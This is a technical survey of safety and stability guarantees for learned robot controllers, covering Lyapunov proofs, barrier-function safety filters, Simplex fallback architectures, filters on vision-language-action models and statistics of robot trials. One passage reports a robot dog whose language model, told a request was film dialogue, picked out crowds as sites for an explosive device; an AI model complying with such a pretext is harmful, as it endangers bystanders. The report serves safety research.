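Feedback removes many of the failures, but the results in the last column come from rejecting the plans that failed the check. The difference was larger when a vision-language model drew the path for a wheeled robot. Only 16 percent of 50 trials were safe when the robot tracked its plans unchecked. In both reported tasks on a real wheeled robot, with plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the robot stayed inside the computed boxes.

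Simulation alone would have been a poor substitute for computing the boxes. In another quadcopter scenario, only seven of a million random runs ended in a collision, but the boxes overlapped the obstacle, which revealed the danger immediately. An overlap isn't proof of a collision, because the boxes are larger than the true set of states. When the loop included a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the boxes grew without limit even though the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

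The method suits tasks with known obstacles and a known limit on disturbances. It can also handle new obstacles, since checking a stored library against them took about 0.12 seconds. But some of the tests replaced the plant's equations with a trained network, and there the proof applies only to that network, not to the physical vehicle. A fixed path also can't express everything a VLA does. For example, a model that would normally change its plan after a cup slips can't do so until its next decision.

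### Bounding each neuron by two lines

Nath and colleagues' proof covers five seconds. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, prove convergence for all time by replacing each neuron's curve with a wedge between two straight lines through the origin (or through the equilibrium, if that is elsewhere). A function φ lies between lines of slope a and b if

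(φ(z) - az)(bz - φ(z)) ≥ 0.

In the running example, the controller u = -3x requires a push of size 3|x|, but the motor delivers at most 1. If nothing is known about x, the motor may deliver almost none of the required push, so the wedge has slopes 0 and 1 and cannot be used to prove stability. If |x| ≤ 0.45, the required push is at most 1.35, so the motor delivers at least 1/1.35, or 74 percent, of it. The effective gain is then at least 2.22, which exceeds the 2 needed to overcome the drift. The same calculation works for every limit on |x| below 0.5, so the wedge gives the exact region of attraction in this example.

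For a whole network, the program looks for a quadratic function V = xᵀPx and a non-negative weight λ for each neuron such that

V(next) - V(now) + λ₁s₁ + ... + λₙsₙ < 0,

where each s is the wedge expression for one neuron. Since no s can be negative, V must fall. The whole expression is quadratic in the state and the neurons' outputs, so the condition reduces to a linear matrix inequality: a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns P and λ must have only negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming can solve this. A second inequality keeps the certified region, an ellipsoid, inside the range where the wedges are valid.

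Yin and colleagues applied this to a pendulum with a limited motor and a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. They put wedges around the motor limit and around the gap between an angle and its sine, which stays below 9 percent of the angle up to 0.73 radians. An extended version of the theorem also covers time delays and dynamics missing from the model. The guarantee covers the plant and network together in a closed loop, unlike those from most methods for larger networks.

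The condition allows each neuron's output to fall anywhere in its wedge, regardless of what the other neurons do, so it can fail even when the loop is stable. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), which uses similar constraints to design controllers, also notes this conservatism. The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so a network with a million neurons would need a matrix with a trillion entries.

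### Networks that are stable by construction

A designer can choose a form of network that is stable for every setting of its weights, instead of checking the network after training. For example, if a memory with contents h and input u updates as h(next) = ah + bu, the influence of its earlier contents fades when a lies strictly between -1 and 1. If training adjusts a free number θ and the program computes a = exp(-exp(θ)), then a always lies between 0 and 1, and no training step can make the memory unstable. State-space layers, which some large sequence models use in place of attention, can apply this to thousands of such memories. Their contents then stay bounded as long as the inputs do, and the guarantee adds almost no computation.

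A recurrent equilibrium network is a more flexible version whose neurons can also feed back into the memory and into each other. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) gives a formula that turns any list of numbers into weights for a contracting network, so ordinary training methods work without constraints. A designer can also fix a Lipschitz bound in advance. This class of networks still includes every stable linear system and every deep feedforward network. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives the underlying matrix inequality, and *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) studies how to shrink a trained network's memory without losing the guarantees.

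Contraction of the network alone doesn't make the closed loop stable. For example, a network that always outputs u = 0 is contracting, but the plant dx/dt = 2x + u diverges under it. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) starts with a conventional controller that already stabilises a quadrotor and uses a network to add a correction. The network receives the reference and the difference between the drone's actual state and the state predicted by a model, but not the tracking error. If the model is exact, that difference contains only outside disturbances, so the network's output can't feed back into its input and start an oscillation.

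The feedback path reappears when the model is inexact. Suppose the true drift in the running example is 2.5x but the model uses 2x, so the prediction error is 0.5x. If the network returns g times this error, the loop becomes dx/dt = -0.5x + 0.5gx, which diverges when g exceeds 1. A Lipschitz bound below 1 on the network prevents this, so the built-in bound matters as much as the contraction.

The network of Pries and Ryll has 256 neurons and 32 memory values. The network and the conventional controller together compute a command in 0.58 milliseconds, compared with about 3 for nonlinear model predictive control. On three paths too aggressive for the motors, the new controller's average errors were 1.42, 1.19 and 1.13 metres, compared with 1.77, 1.06 and 0.84 for predictive control, so the guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat on two of the three. When the drone's mass was 30 percent higher than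 in the model, the new controller did not crash in any of 30 simulated flights, while predictive control crashed in 10 percent.

With an outside force of 15 newtons, about twice the drone's weight, the new controller crashed in one of 30 flights, compared with 27 percent of flights for predictive control. The paper calls its stability guarantees universal, but the proof assumes that the conventional controller stabilises the drone under every bounded disturbance, and real motors can't always deliver the thrust this requires.

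### Balance in humanoids and other legged robots

The gravity-compensation proof fails for a humanoid because nothing bolts its feet to the floor. The motors can move its joints, but they can't directly push its body sideways. Let c be the horizontal position of its centre of mass, at a constant height H, and p the point where the floor's force acts on the foot. A simple model of standing gives

dξ/dt = ω(ξ - p), where ξ = c + (dc/dt)/ω and ω = √(9.8/H), with H in metres.

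As in the running example, the deviation grows by itself and the control p has a limit, here because the floor can push only where the foot touches it. With the centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor, a deviation doubles every 0.19 seconds. Once ξ passes the edge of the foot, no ankle torque can bring it back in this model, and the robot has to take a step.

Learned networks now make most of these decisions, usually by sending target joint angles to a PD controller. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Zeng, Yin and colleagues do this with a transformer that learned from 102 million frames of human motion to control the Unitree G1, a 1.3-metre humanoid with 29 joints. *SONIC* (2025) describes a similar controller that was trained for 21,000 GPU-hours and has up to 42 million parameters, about four times as many as Helix 02's balance network. *HoloMotion-1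 Technical Report* (2026) describes another transformer that follows human motions in real time, and the policy in *SuperMimic* (2026) performs acrobatic motions on a physical G1. The recurrent equilibrium network on the quadrotor, by comparison, has 256 neurons.

Nobody seems to have published a stability proof for any of these humanoid controllers, so the evidence comes from measurements. In simulation, Zeng and colleagues' controller followed 97.2 percent of 10,000 unseen motions closely enough to count as a success. During training, they varied friction and the mass of the hands and pushed the robot at random. This probably explains much of the controller's robustness, but it gives no bound on the robot's behaviour under harder pushes or on slipperier floors than those in training.

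Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also describe stability analysis of humanoid policies as lacking, and they offer a partial remedy. They start from a function V that some known controller can make fall at a rate of at least λ, and charge the learner the cost

ℓ = βV + ρ · max(0, dV/dt + λV)

per second, where β and ρ are positive weights and later costs count less by a factor e^(-γt). The known controller avoids the second term entirely, so its total cost is at most βV/(γ + λ). The lowest possible cost J can't be higher than this. Under the optimal policy, J changes at the rate γJ - ℓ, and since ℓ ≥ βV ≥ (γ + λ)J,

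dJ/dt ≤ -λJ.

J is therefore a Lyapunov function, and the optimal policy converges exponentially within some region. Adding a penalty on effort, as engineers do in practice, weakens the result. The proof then requires later costs to count nearly as much as present ones, for the same reason that heavy discounting caused problems in Long and colleagues' example.

A trained network is not the optimal policy. Olkin and colleagues prove that a policy within a known distance of the optimal one keeps the state within a bounded distance of the target, but nobody knows how to compute how far a large network is from the optimal policy. The bounds held for a trained controller on a double integrator at 2,000 sampled starting states. A G1 policy trained with these rewards went from standing into a steady walk, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Olkin and colleagues leave the choice of network, the random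 actions used in training and foot impacts to future work.

Zinage and colleagues come closer to a proof for a trained legged robot. They train a four-legged robot's policy together with a second network that outputs the matrix M, and penalise violations of the contraction condition during training. In a handstand test, their robot stayed on its platform while robots trained by three other methods left it. The penalty applies only at the states visited in training, so they use Lipschitz bounds to extend the result to the states between them. But their theory assumes smooth equations and contraction at every state, and a robot lying on its back need not converge with one standing up under the same commands. The condition also can't hold strictly for horizontal position if the policy receives only joint angles, for the same reason that arms commanded by changes in position stay apart.

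### Contact, slipping and unknown loads

Contact violates the smoothness assumption even for a simple arm. Suppose two copies of a hand move towards a table at 0.2 metres per second, one a millimetre ahead of the other. When the first touches the table and stops, the second keeps moving for another 5 milliseconds. Their speeds, which were equal, now differ by 0.2 metres per second, so the usual distance between their states, which includes velocity, briefly grows. The matrix A is undefined at the instant of impact. A tube proof for free motion therefore holds only until the hand touches something, and contact requires another argument, such as one based on passivity.

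Slipping changes the limit on the control. A foot can push sideways only as hard as friction allows, so a wet floor reduces the available force even when the motors work perfectly. Suppose the available push in the running example falls from 1 to 0.8. The region from which the plant can recover then shrinks from |x| < 0.5 to |x| < 0.4. The reference limiter, designed for a push of 1, still permits the state x = 0.45 with r = 0.35. The drift there is 0.9, which exceeds the available push of 0.8, so the state escapes.

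An unknown load can have the same effect on an unstable plant, although it only made the fixed arm sag. If a load raises the drift from 2x to 2.5x while r stays at 0.35, the loop becomes dx/dt = -0.5x + 0.35 and the state moves toward 0.7. The motor saturates on the way, at x = 0.45, where the drift of 1.125 exceeds the motor's limit of 1, so the state never returns.

The engineer can allow for this if someone states the heaviest load in advance. With the commanded reference r limited to 0.19, a state that starts within 0.38 of zero stays within that distance for every drift between 2x and 2.5x. But this limit almost halves the robot's range, and with the heaviest load the state can settle at twice the commanded reference.

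## Safety filters and fallback controllers

The reference limiter slowed every command, including harmless ones. A safety filter changes the network's action only when it would put the system at risk of leaving a specified set of safe states, and then changes it as little as possible. The engineer doesn't have to know how the network chose the action. In the running example, the motor limit is again |u| ≤ 1 and the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.4.

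### The barrier condition

The filter uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Here h = 0.16 - x² will do. (The barrier function in Tedrake's notes has the opposite sign and may never increase, which is stricter.) This h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, the motor can deliver some input that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ -5h.

At the edge, h is zero, so h can't fall and the state can't cross. Further inside, h may fall quickly, and the filter seldom has to act. The designer chooses the rate, here 5, and a higher rate lets the state approach the edge faster.

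Since dh/dt = -2x(2x + u), the condition for positive x becomes

u ≤ 0.4/x - 4.5x.

Suppose the state is 0.35 and the network proposes u = 0.5. The filter then works as follows:

1. It evaluates the condition. Here h is 0.0375, and u may be at most about -0.43.
2. It solves a small optimisation problem, which is to minimise (u - 0.5)² subject to the condition and the motor limit.
3. It sends the answer, -0.43, to the motor. If the network had proposed -0.6, that command would have passed unchanged.

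For a robot with many joints, the second step is usually a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. If the network keeps proposing 0.5, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged until x reaches about 0.25. After that, x slowly approaches 0.4 but never reaches it.

A larger safe set can make the filter useless. With |x| ≤ 0.6 and h = 0.36 - x², holding the state at the edge requires u = -1.2, which the motor can't deliver. The filter finds permitted inputs until x reaches about 0.57, but no controller can keep the state in the set once x passes 0.5. The engineer has to check the condition over the whole set in advance, using the real motor limit. This is easy for |x| ≤ 0.4, where the strictest requirement is u = -0.8, at the edge. For a barrier with many variables, the check requires a verifier like those used for small neural controllers.

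The filter guarantees that a state that starts in the set stays in it, whatever the network proposes, provided that the dynamics, the state estimate and the input limits are as assumed. If the true drift is 2.5x, the filter still commands -0.8 at the edge, so the state leaves at 0.2 per second, and even the maximum input can't bring it back. If the camera reads 0.02 too low, the state can settle at 0.43, outside the set. The filter must also run often enough, because it enforces the condition only at the moments when it runs.

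### Keeping a way back

A formula for h is hard to find when the robot has many joints. A predictive safety filter does without one by always keeping a backup plan. It needs a small set that a simple controller provably never leaves, such as |x| ≤ 1/3 under u = -3x. At each step it does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. From there, it searches for a sequence of permitted inputs that stays in the safe set and ends in the small set.
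3. If it finds one, the robot executes the proposed action, and the filter stores the sequence as its new backup plan.
4. If it finds none, the robot executes the next input of the old plan. Some versions look instead for the nearest action that does have a plan.

With 0.1-second steps, a proposal of 0.5 at x = 0.25 leads to x = 0.36. The filter accepts it because one step of full push would bring x back to 0.33. If the network proposes 0.5 again, the next state would be x = 0.50, which is outside the safe set, so the robot executes the stored push instead.

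If the search fails or runs out of time, the controller can keep following the old plan, which is still valid. The method also works with the badly chosen limit of 0.6. No state above about 0.48 has a plan that reaches the small set within one second, so the filter rejects every action that leads to such a state. The method requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, with a model good enough to predict the whole plan.

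Engineers have begun to state the rules for such filters in natural language. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a navigation filter that turns these instructions into limits on position and motion. The filter then scores sampled alternatives to the robot's path and picks one close to the original that keeps a positive safety margin.

### The Simplex architecture

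The Simplex architecture takes control away from the network instead of correcting individual actions. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers and update software on safety-critical machines. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one drives the plant.

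In the running example, the safe controller can be u = -3x, which never lets the state leave |x| ≤ 0.4. The monitor has to switch to it early enough that the state stays in this range even if the network pushes outward at full strength until the next check. With a check every 0.05 seconds, it must switch at |x| = 0.31, and with a check every 0.1 seconds, at |x| = 0.24. With a check every 0.3 seconds, the shortest time between π0.7's chunks, no threshold works, because a full-strength push between checks can take the state from 0 to 0.41. The monitor therefore has to check the actions within a chunk as the robot executes them.

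The fallback controller doesn't have to do the task, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. This makes the approach practical, because a controller that only has to retreat can be simple enough to verify. The fallback must also differ from the primary controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components. For example, if a VLA misreads a glass door, a second copy of it would make the same error.

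In principle, developers can then retrain the network every week without changing the proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the promise of the architecture, but warns that a widely used certification pattern violates the conditions for it. Developers can easily lose the separation by accident. If they test a filter only with a network that keeps |x| below 0.3, they will not discover that a safe set of 0.6 fails, and the next network may leave the tested range.

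### Safe but stuck

None of these guarantees covers progress. If the network in the running example keeps outputting 0.5, the barrier filter ends up holding the state near 0.4 indefinitely, with a push of about -0.8. The same deadlock occurs when an arm's target lies straight behind a box. The network commands forward motion, the filter removes it, and neither component plans a way round. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticises most runtime filters for driving because they check for collisions and road boundaries but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

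A switching filter can also chatter, or switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds and switches to the fallback above 0.3. If the same network keeps commanding 0.5, the command jumps between 0.5 and about -0.9 some 20 times a second, which wears the gears. The usual remedy is to return control to the network only below a lower threshold, such as 0.2. The jumps then come about twice a second, but the robot still makes no progress. A barrier filter avoids most of this chatter because its correction grows gradually.

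### Barrier filters on VLAs

Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier filters on π0.5. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras supply points on its surface, and the program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier h is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, so the plane separates the two when h is positive. The filter's correction takes 0.36 milliseconds per step.

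The barrier is an explicit formula, and Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the program has chosen the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the object and the gripper. These two assumptions are about perception and remain unproved.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do without a separate vision-language model in *Your Model Already Knows*. They found that one of π0.5's attention heads reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle, and updates all the positions at every step. It protects only the gripper from collisions. The whole procedure takes 49 milliseconds on average, and the control loop allows 50, so some steps probably overrun.

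*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to the wrist and forearm, using five ellipsoids in all. It follows a moving hazard by tracking points in the camera image.

All three groups used SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tabletop simulations with objects placed in the robot's way, and two added moving hazards. The table gives average percentages of episodes without and with each filter. A safe success is a task completed without a collision.

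| Filter | Hazards | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Static | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 | Not reported |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Static | 82.3 → 27.4 | 56.4 → 69.3 | 15.8 → 56.8 |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Moving | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 | 21.4 → 55.8 |
| Five ellipsoids (Agarwal) | Static | 83.4 → 27.0 | 60.0 → 60.3 | 15.1 → 51.7 |
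| Five ellipsoids (Agarwal) | Moving | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 | 29.4 → 50.4 |

The rows can't be used to rank the filters, because the groups moved the hazards and counted collisions differently. Agarwal, for example, counts any episode in which the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre as a collision. But the improvement is large in every row, and it holds up outside the group that first reported it. When Agarwal ran the public AEGIS code on the static scenes, with a different model to name the hazard, the collision rate was 30.8 percent, close to the original figure.

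A filter backed by a theorem still lets the robot collide in more than a quarter of episodes. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception, along with arm links that the filter doesn't guard. Agarwal's results suggest that these causes are only part of the explanation. With hazards that moved 30 centimetres away, the five-ellipsoid filter reduced the collision rate from 46.0 to 22.4 percent, and to 18.4 percent when it was given the hazard's exact shape and motion.

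The rest must come from other differences between the theorem's assumptions and the robot. The filter does not protect the elbow and upper arm, it only approximates how the links will move, and each command stays in force until the next. The condition also leaves out the hazard's speed. In the running example, suppose the edge of the safe set moves inward from 0.4 at 0.1 per second. Keeping the state inside the set then takes a push of -0.9, but a filter that treats the edge as fixed commands -0.8, so the state ends up outside.

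A filter must also specify what happens when no permitted action exists. KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's filter executes the network's original action and logs it, so it offers no protection in the worst situations. The paper acknowledges this and describes the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

A filter can raise task success because a robot that knocks over a carton often can't reach the object behind it. But the filter also turns some collisions into unfinished tasks. In Agarwal's static scenes, 1.5 percent of episodes were safe but incomplete without a filter, and 21.9 percent with a filter that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, one reason was that the filter lifted the arm to heights that rarely appear in the network's training data, where the network behaved erratically. The network also can't account for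 the corrections until it computes its next chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) tries to avoid this conflict between filter and network by applying the barrier constraints while the model is still generating the action.

Agarwal's test with a small physical arm provides some evidence from hardware. The arm touched a hand-carried hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

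### Filters learned from images

Nobody can draw an ellipsoid around "the sweets have spilled". Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot lift an open bag of Skittles and learned the whole filter from data. Their world model is a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how an action changes it. A classifier l, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, is negative for failures. A further network then learns a value V that satisfies

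V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }.

V is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does. In the running example, if failure means |x| > 0.6, V is already negative at x = 0.51, before the failure occurs. When V gets too low, a learned safety policy takes over.

In tests, this filter reduced safety violations by 63.6 percent compared with an unfiltered imitation policy. But training only approximately solves the equation for V, and even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

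The first version switched abruptly between policies. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaced the switch with a barrier condition, which lets V shrink by only a limited fraction per step. The filter samples thousands of actions in about 10 milliseconds and picks the permitted one closest to the network's proposal. For this to work, V must fall gradually towards the edge of the safe set. A classifier's output tends to stay flat and then drop suddenly, as if h were 1 everywhere in the safe set and -1 outside, so it doesn't show that the edge is near. The training therefore penalises steep slopes in V.

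They tested it with 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements of the bag:

| Filter | Spilled | Safe, but bag not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter replaced every spill with a stall, a clear case of the deadlock problem. The learned barrier did much better but has no formal guarantee, as its developers state.

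It also gives up part of the independence from the main policy that makes filters attractive. V has to be accurate for the actions the main policy will propose, so half of the training data came from a policy doing the task. When trained without that half, the filter let the robot spill sweets in 20 percent of trials that used a deliberately unsafe lifting motion. Developers who replace the main policy have to test such a filter again and perhaps retrain it.

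A learned filter also can't distinguish states that its encoder merges. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe state can share one latent state. If an encoder rounded x to the nearest 0.2, then 0.35 and 0.45 would both become 0.4, and the filter would have to forbid both or allow both. *When World Models Lie* (2026) discusses another weakness, wrong predictions by the world model.

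### When the unsafe set depends on context

Every filter described so far assumes that someone has decided which states are unsafe. In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that for robots with foundation models, whether a state is unsafe depends on context. The senior author, George Pappas, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand (GRASP Lab, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, 2026). Barez, a co-author, observes in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the arm's motion can be identical in both cases. The team wants several layers of protection: explicit rules in the model's prompt, checks at several stages of the system, and training data that covers safety.

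The hot-water rule becomes a set of states that a filter can use once the state includes the tilt of the kettle and the position of every hand nearby. The forbidden states are those with the kettle tilted and a hand under the spout. Water already in the air is beyond control, like a state above 0.5 in the running example, so the filter must start righting the kettle before the hand arrives.

Rules about places are the easiest for a safety filter to handle. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a filter for mobile robots in which a vision-language model generates the rules from live images of the scene. The rules can use four relations: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. For example, AROUND(wet floor sign) forbids the floor near the sign, and BETWEEN can forbid the gap between two traffic cones, even though the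 robot could easily drive through it. A segmentation program marks the forbidden regions in the image and projects them onto a map, and h is the distance to the nearest forbidden cell.

In 30 simulated trials where the robot's ordinary controller headed for a forbidden place, CORE prevented the violation in 93 percent. Rules written in advance by a language model that hadn't seen the scene prevented it in 17 percent. Plain obstacle avoidance prevented none, because there were no obstacles to avoid. On a physical four-legged robot, CORE handled 87 percent of 30 safe and unsafe tasks correctly.

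Under CORE's probabilistic guarantee, at least 90 percent of trajectories will be safe, provided that the estimated chance of detecting an unsafe region is correct. That estimate was calibrated on model tests with 100 images. The guarantee also assumes that a new rule never classifies the robot's current position as unsafe. This second assumption can easily fail when a person steps out of a doorway, because the vision-language model takes about 4 seconds to answer, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in that time.

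Other rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "Don't put salad on a board that has touched raw chicken." An engineer can still write this rule as a set of states by adding a variable to the state that records whether the board is contaminated. Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, does this systematically. RoboGuard uses a language model to translate safety rules into temporal logic for the current scene, then checks the robot's plan against them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places this kind of reasoning in a slow loop that runs about once a second, with barrier filters in a fast loop beneath it. When a rule is hard to put into words, a picture may be enough. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and a latent filter adapts to it.

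Some safety rules cannot be usefully expressed as a set of safe states. Barez describes a robot dog whose language model, told that the request was dialogue for a film, picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device. Each position on the dog's route would have been acceptable for a robot delivering food. The danger lay in the parcel and the purpose, which distance sensors don't measure, so a barrier function on the dog's movements would not have stopped it. Only a check on the instruction or the plan could catch this, and no invariance theorem covers such a check.

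### When stopping is not safe

CORE's optimisation problem always has a solution because, in its model, the robot's velocity follows the command directly, so the robot can always stand still. Stopping works nearly as well for an arm bolted to a table, which can brake and hold its posture, although a moving obstacle can still hit it. In the GRASP Lab article, Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough for earlier robots, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

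The plant in the running example can't stop in this way, and an emergency button that cuts the power would cause it to fail. With the power off, u is zero, and a deviation of 0.2 passes 0.5 in 0.46 seconds, after which restoring the power doesn't help. From 0.4, the edge of the safe set, the deviation reaches 0.5 in only 0.11 seconds.

A standing humanoid is this kind of plant. If it loses power, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Locking the joints helps only if the robot is already almost still with its weight over its feet; in mid-stride, it would topple. Barez calls for zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and for a physical emergency brake. A barrier filter is well suited to enforcing the zones, but the brake on a balancing robot can't just cut the power, which is one reason such robots need separate safety standards.

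To stop safely, a humanoid has to finish its step, lower itself into a crouch or onto its knees, and only then switch off its motors. This takes a few seconds, during which its power, motors and balance sensors must keep working. A balance controller must also keep running when the foundation model is no longer in control. Simplex requires that controller to be verified, so a learned balance network without a stability proof doesn't qualify.

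## What trials can show where proof is missing

Engineers can test a balance network that no verifier can handle, but each trial covers one starting state for a limited time. With the motor limit |u| ≤ 1, runs that start at x = 0.499999 and x = 0.500001 have reached only 0.478 and 0.522 after five seconds. A tester who counts any value below 0.6 at that point as a success would pass both runs, though only the first converges.

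Many trials in situations drawn at random from a stated distribution can bound how often the robot fails on that distribution, whereas a stability proof covers every state in its region.

### Counting trials without a failure

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 - p)^n. After n successes, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

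p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

At 95 percent confidence, 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 percent, and 2,995 support one below 0.1 percent. The confidence level describes the method. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, at most 1 in 20 series of 299 trials would finish without a failure.

A single failure in 299 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 percent. To allow for one failure, a tester needs 473 trials to support the 1 percent claim and 4,742 to support the 0.1 percent claim, and has to choose the number in advance. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent and the tester plans 299 trials but extends the series to 473 after one failure, the chance of wrongly passing the robot rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent. The risk is greater when a developer selects among several versions. If ten networks each fail 1 percent of the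 time, the chance that at least one completes 299 trials without a failure is about 40 percent.

Sequential tests let the tester stop early without raising the error rate, because the error calculation includes every point at which the tester might stop. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), one such test for comparing imitation-learned policies needs up to 32 percent fewer trials.

The survey also warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Suppose a tester runs ten trials on each of 30 days, and the morning light determines whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. If all 300 trials succeed, they provide only as much information as 30 independent successes, so the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

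### A million trajectories and no excluded state

Li and colleagues could not verify the 12-dimensional quadrotor controller, but more than a million simulated trajectories converged. If the starting states were drawn independently, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 3 in a million starting states fail to converge. As with the 300 starts drawn for the running example, this does not rule out failure from any particular untested state.

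In high dimensions, a region that fills a small share of the volume can also span a wide range of every variable. In a 12-dimensional box, a smaller box that spans 35 percent of each variable's range fills about 3 millionths of the volume, so a million uniform samples could plausibly miss it. If the drone fails inside that smaller box and a gust or a faulty command tends to push it there, failures in use will be far more common than the sampled share suggests.

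### How few trials most papers run

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 never stated the number of trials. Among the 39 that gave a count for each reported rate, the median was 15 trials. Even 15 successes out of 15 are consistent with a true failure rate of 18 percent. Twenty trials per method are too few to distinguish statistically between two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

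Uncertainty about a policy's success rate shrinks slowly as trials are added. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and 10 points after 100, for a policy that succeeds about half the time.

### Bounding an error instead of counting failures

Success and failure are a crude record when a perception contract needs a number for the camera's error. Conformal prediction supplies one without a model of the camera. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the common version, which calibrates a finished predictor on data held out from training. For the running example's camera, it could work like this:

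1. The engineer fixes the perception network and the controller, and runs the loop 99 times from randomly drawn starts.
2. For each run, the engineer measures the largest gap between the reported and the true position. This is the run's score.
3. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest, q. In general, with n scores and an allowed miss rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 - α), rounded up.
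4. In the next run, the error stays at or below q throughout with probability at least 95 percent.

The last step follows by symmetry if the new run is drawn in the same way as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of landing in the first 95. The engineer can then use q as the error limit e in the perception contract for such a run. Scores are given to whole runs rather than single images because a 5 percent miss rate per image, at 50 images a second, would allow an average of 2.5 misses every second.

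The 95 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a q that is too small. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version that accounts for unlucky sets with a binomial calculation and requires independent scores. With 99 runs, the 98th smallest score gives at least 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence. By the same calculation, the largest of 299 scores gives at least 99 percent coverage with the same confidence, which matches the zero-failure bound.

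The guarantee's scope depends on what the engineer scores. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates an alarm on successful runs only. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate but does not limit how many real failures the alarm misses.

### When the policy changes its own test data

The symmetry argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new scores would not change their joint probability. Changing the policy can break this because it can change the scenes the camera records. Suppose the camera's error is always a tenth of the distance to the target. With the controller used for calibration, every run stays within 0.1 of the target, so no error exceeds 0.01. If the engineer then installs a network that swings out to 0.4 before returning, the error reaches 0.04 with the same camera.

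A bound on prediction error can stop holding once a controller uses it. For example, a robot might predict where people will walk, calibrate its prediction error, and then keep that much extra distance from them. People react to the more cautious robot by walking differently, so the calibrated error no longer applies. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift and looks for a safety margin that stays the same when it is recalibrated with the controller using it.

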